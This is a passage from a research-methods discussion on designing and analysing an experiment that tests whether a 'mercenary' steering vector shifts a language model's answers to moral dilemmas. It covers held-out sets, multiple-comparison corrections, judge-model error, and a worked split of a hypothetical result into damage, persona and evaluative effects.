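The remedy is to calculate one shift per dilemma and analyse those shifts. A cluster bootstrap can provide the confidence interval by repeatedly drawing whole dilemmas at random, with all their answers, and recalculating the average shift. Variants of a dilemma also have to stay together, so the versions of the gang-leader story with one hostage, with fifty hostages and set on a Tuesday count as one dilemma. Xu and Sun likewise counted each situation once, although they put the instruction before some copies of it and after others.

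### Fixing the layer, dose and analysis in advance

A researcher who tries six doses at five layers has 30 chances of a false positive. At the 5% level, the probability of at least one is 79% if the tests are independent. The best way to avoid this is to use separate sets of dilemmas for building the vectors, for choosing the dose and layer, and for the final test.

Raj followed this order. For sycophancy, Raj used 900 questions to build the vector, 300 development questions to choose the settings and 300 for the test. Raj first chose the layer by its effect on behaviour, then chose the strength with the largest effect among those that kept the estimated loss on three general benchmarks within a set limit, judged by the pessimistic end of a confidence interval. Raj then fixed the settings, whatever the later results. The average effect was 0.125 on the development questions and 0.124 on the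 test questions, so the selection had not exaggerated it.

The limits on damage were less reliable. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 9 of 24 settings kept both their effect and their benchmark scores on new questions, compared with 40 of 55 with a limit of 3 points. At the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics test the limit did not cover, fell by 10.2 points on average. The researcher should therefore apply the limit to factual questions about dilemmas, which resemble the moral test more closely than general benchmarks do.

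The development set should also be larger, and sixty dilemmas would be safer than the four Xu and Sun used. Their small set may be why the three settings that looked useful on it failed on new dilemmas. The experiment should use the development set to choose a layer for each random direction, just as it does for the mercenary vector. This removes the advantage that the real vectors had in Raj's comparison.

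Suppose the researcher settles on a dose of 0.1 at layer 14 during development. Before the test, the researcher writes down three main comparisons: the shift in the low-baseline dilemmas, the shift in the high-baseline dilemmas, and the low-baseline shift under the chaplain prompt. The other doses are used only to show how the effect grows or reverses.

Three tests still need a correction for multiple comparisons. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first failure. P-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.040 would all pass. The Bonferroni correction compares each with 0.05/3, or about 0.017, so only the smallest would pass. With 100 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. That is just below the strictest threshold for five tests (0.01) but above the one for six (about 0.0083).

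A claim that *no* dose changes the choices by 5 points or more requires every dose to pass its own equivalence test, so one dose with a real effect will usually defeat it. Xu and Sun point out that such a claim needs no correction for multiple testing. However, requiring every dose to pass lowers the chance of success. If four doses each have an 80% chance of passing and their results are independent, all four pass only 41% of the time.

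### Judge models and human raters

Suppose a judge model classifies the free-text answers, and among answers that spare the leader, it wrongly records killing in 2% of the plain ones and 8% of those written in the mercenary's voice. Steering that changes only style would then appear to raise the killing rate by up to 6 percentage points, which is more than the study's margin.

A second judge from another model family can expose some of these errors. In Xu and Sun's study, the second judge scored Kantian reasoning 0.26 to 0.39 lower than the main judge on a scale from 0 to 1, so an absolute score from either judge means little. Xu and Sun also tested their main judge with altered answers, such as ones that reasoned about a different situation, and it gave these no credit for applying a theory. A similar test here would rewrite plain answers in a mercenary's voice, without changing the choice,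 to check whether the judge's verdict stays the same.

Two models may still misread gruff language in the same way, so people need to check a sample without knowing which condition each answer came from. Two hundred answers per condition would be enough to estimate an error rate of 8% to within about 4 percentage points. Raj hid the condition from the judge but did not compare its ratings with human ones. The raters should assess the quality and consistency of the moral reasoning as well as the verdict, as Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar recommend in *Beyond Verdicts*.

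Answers that never finish should stay in the data and be counted as invalid. Raj compared matched sets of three answers (steered one way, unsteered and steered the other way) and dropped a set if any of its answers never finished. This removed 12 of 288 sets, all from Llama 3.1 8B. The rule keeps the comparison balanced, but in a study of whether steering damages the model, it would discard some of the clearest evidence.

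### What each explanation predicts

Unless otherwise noted, the predictions below are for the mercenary vector at a positive dose. For the evaluative effect, they assume the model now gives more weight to people's lives and safety than to rules.

| Result | Style change | Persona effect | Evaluative effect | Degradation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercenary voice | Stronger | Stronger | Little change | Erratic |
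| Rule-breaking, low baseline | No change | Rises where a mercenary would break the rule | Rises | Rises towards 50% |
| Rule-breaking, high baseline | No change | Falls where a mercenary wouldn't help | Rises | Falls towards 50% |
| Clear-cut cases | No change | Change where the character is callous | No change | More wrong answers |
| Non-moral choices | No change | Follow the character's tastes | No change | Move towards 50% |
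| Factual questions | Correct | Correct | Correct | More errors |
| Fifty hostages instead of one | Matters as before | Depends on the character | Matters more | Matters less |
| Reversed vector | Choices unchanged | Depends on the opposite character | Choices move the other way | Same drift towards 50% |
| Chaplain prompt added | No change | Shift disappears | Shift remains | Drift remains |

The low-baseline dilemmas alone cannot identify the cause, because rule-breaking rises there in three of the four columns. The high-baseline dilemmas and the chaplain prompt do most to distinguish the effects. A persona effect is the hardest to predict, since it depends on what kind of mercenary the model portrays. The researcher can make the predictions for that effect more definite by running the mercenary prompt and recording them before looking at the vector's results.

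### Dividing a mixed result

Suppose the study produces these results. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every dilemma in a set has the same baseline.

| Measure | Without the vector | With the mercenary vector |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking, low baseline | 20% | 44% |
| Rule-breaking, high baseline | 80% | 74% |
| Low baseline, chaplain prompt | 12% | 22.3% |
| High baseline, chaplain prompt | 84% | 86.2% |
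| Factual questions correct (two options) | 98% | 93.2% |

The low-baseline rate rose by 24 points. None of the 100 random directions raised it by more than 9, so a general push is not enough to explain the rise.

Damage can be estimated from accuracy on the factual questions, which has fallen by 4.8 points. Normal accuracy is 48 points above chance, so the drop is what we would see if the model guessed on 10% of the questions. If it also guesses in 10% of the dilemmas, damage alone would raise the low-baseline rate from 20% to 23%, which accounts for about 3 of the 24 points.

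The chaplain prompt shows how much of the remaining effect depends on the role. Guessing alone would move the chaplain's rates to 15.8% in the low-baseline dilemmas and 80.6% in the high-baseline ones. The observed rates are 6.5 and 5.6 points higher, and with 215 dilemmas the standard error is about 1.7 points. More guessing can't explain both gaps, because it would raise the first prediction but lower the second. With the guesses removed, the vector raises the chaplain's log-odds of breaking the rule by about 0.56 in both sets.

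In the high-baseline dilemmas, the vector raised rule-breaking with the chaplain prompt but lowered it without that prompt. We would expect the drop from a mercenary, who would leave the stranger by the road. If the mercenary persona were also affecting the answers under the chaplain prompt, rule-breaking should have fallen there too.

In the model's default role, the same correction for guessing gives a total shift of 1.12 in the low-baseline dilemmas. Half of this shift, 0.56, remains when the role changes. Adding that half to the damage raises the rate from 23% to 32.4%, and adding the role-dependent half raises it to 44%. The 24-point increase therefore consists of about 3 points from damage, 9 from a shift that persists across roles and 12 from the persona effect.

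The high-baseline dilemmas support this division. Damage and the persistent shift together would have produced a rate of 83.8%, but the observed rate is 74%. The role lowered the rate by almost 10 points in a set where it would not be expected to make the model break more rules.

The 9 persistent points may reflect an evaluative effect. This is more likely if the number of hostages affects the steered chaplain's judgements more than the unsteered one's, and if the acceptability vector produces a similar pattern across the dilemmas. It is less likely if the shift disappears under a third role, such as a schoolteacher.

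The number of points attributed to each effect also depends on the order in which the researcher adds them. If the researcher adds the damage last, it accounts for less than 1 point instead of 3, because guessing hardly changes a rate that is already close to 50%. The paper should therefore report the share of guesses and the two shifts in log-odds alongside the points.
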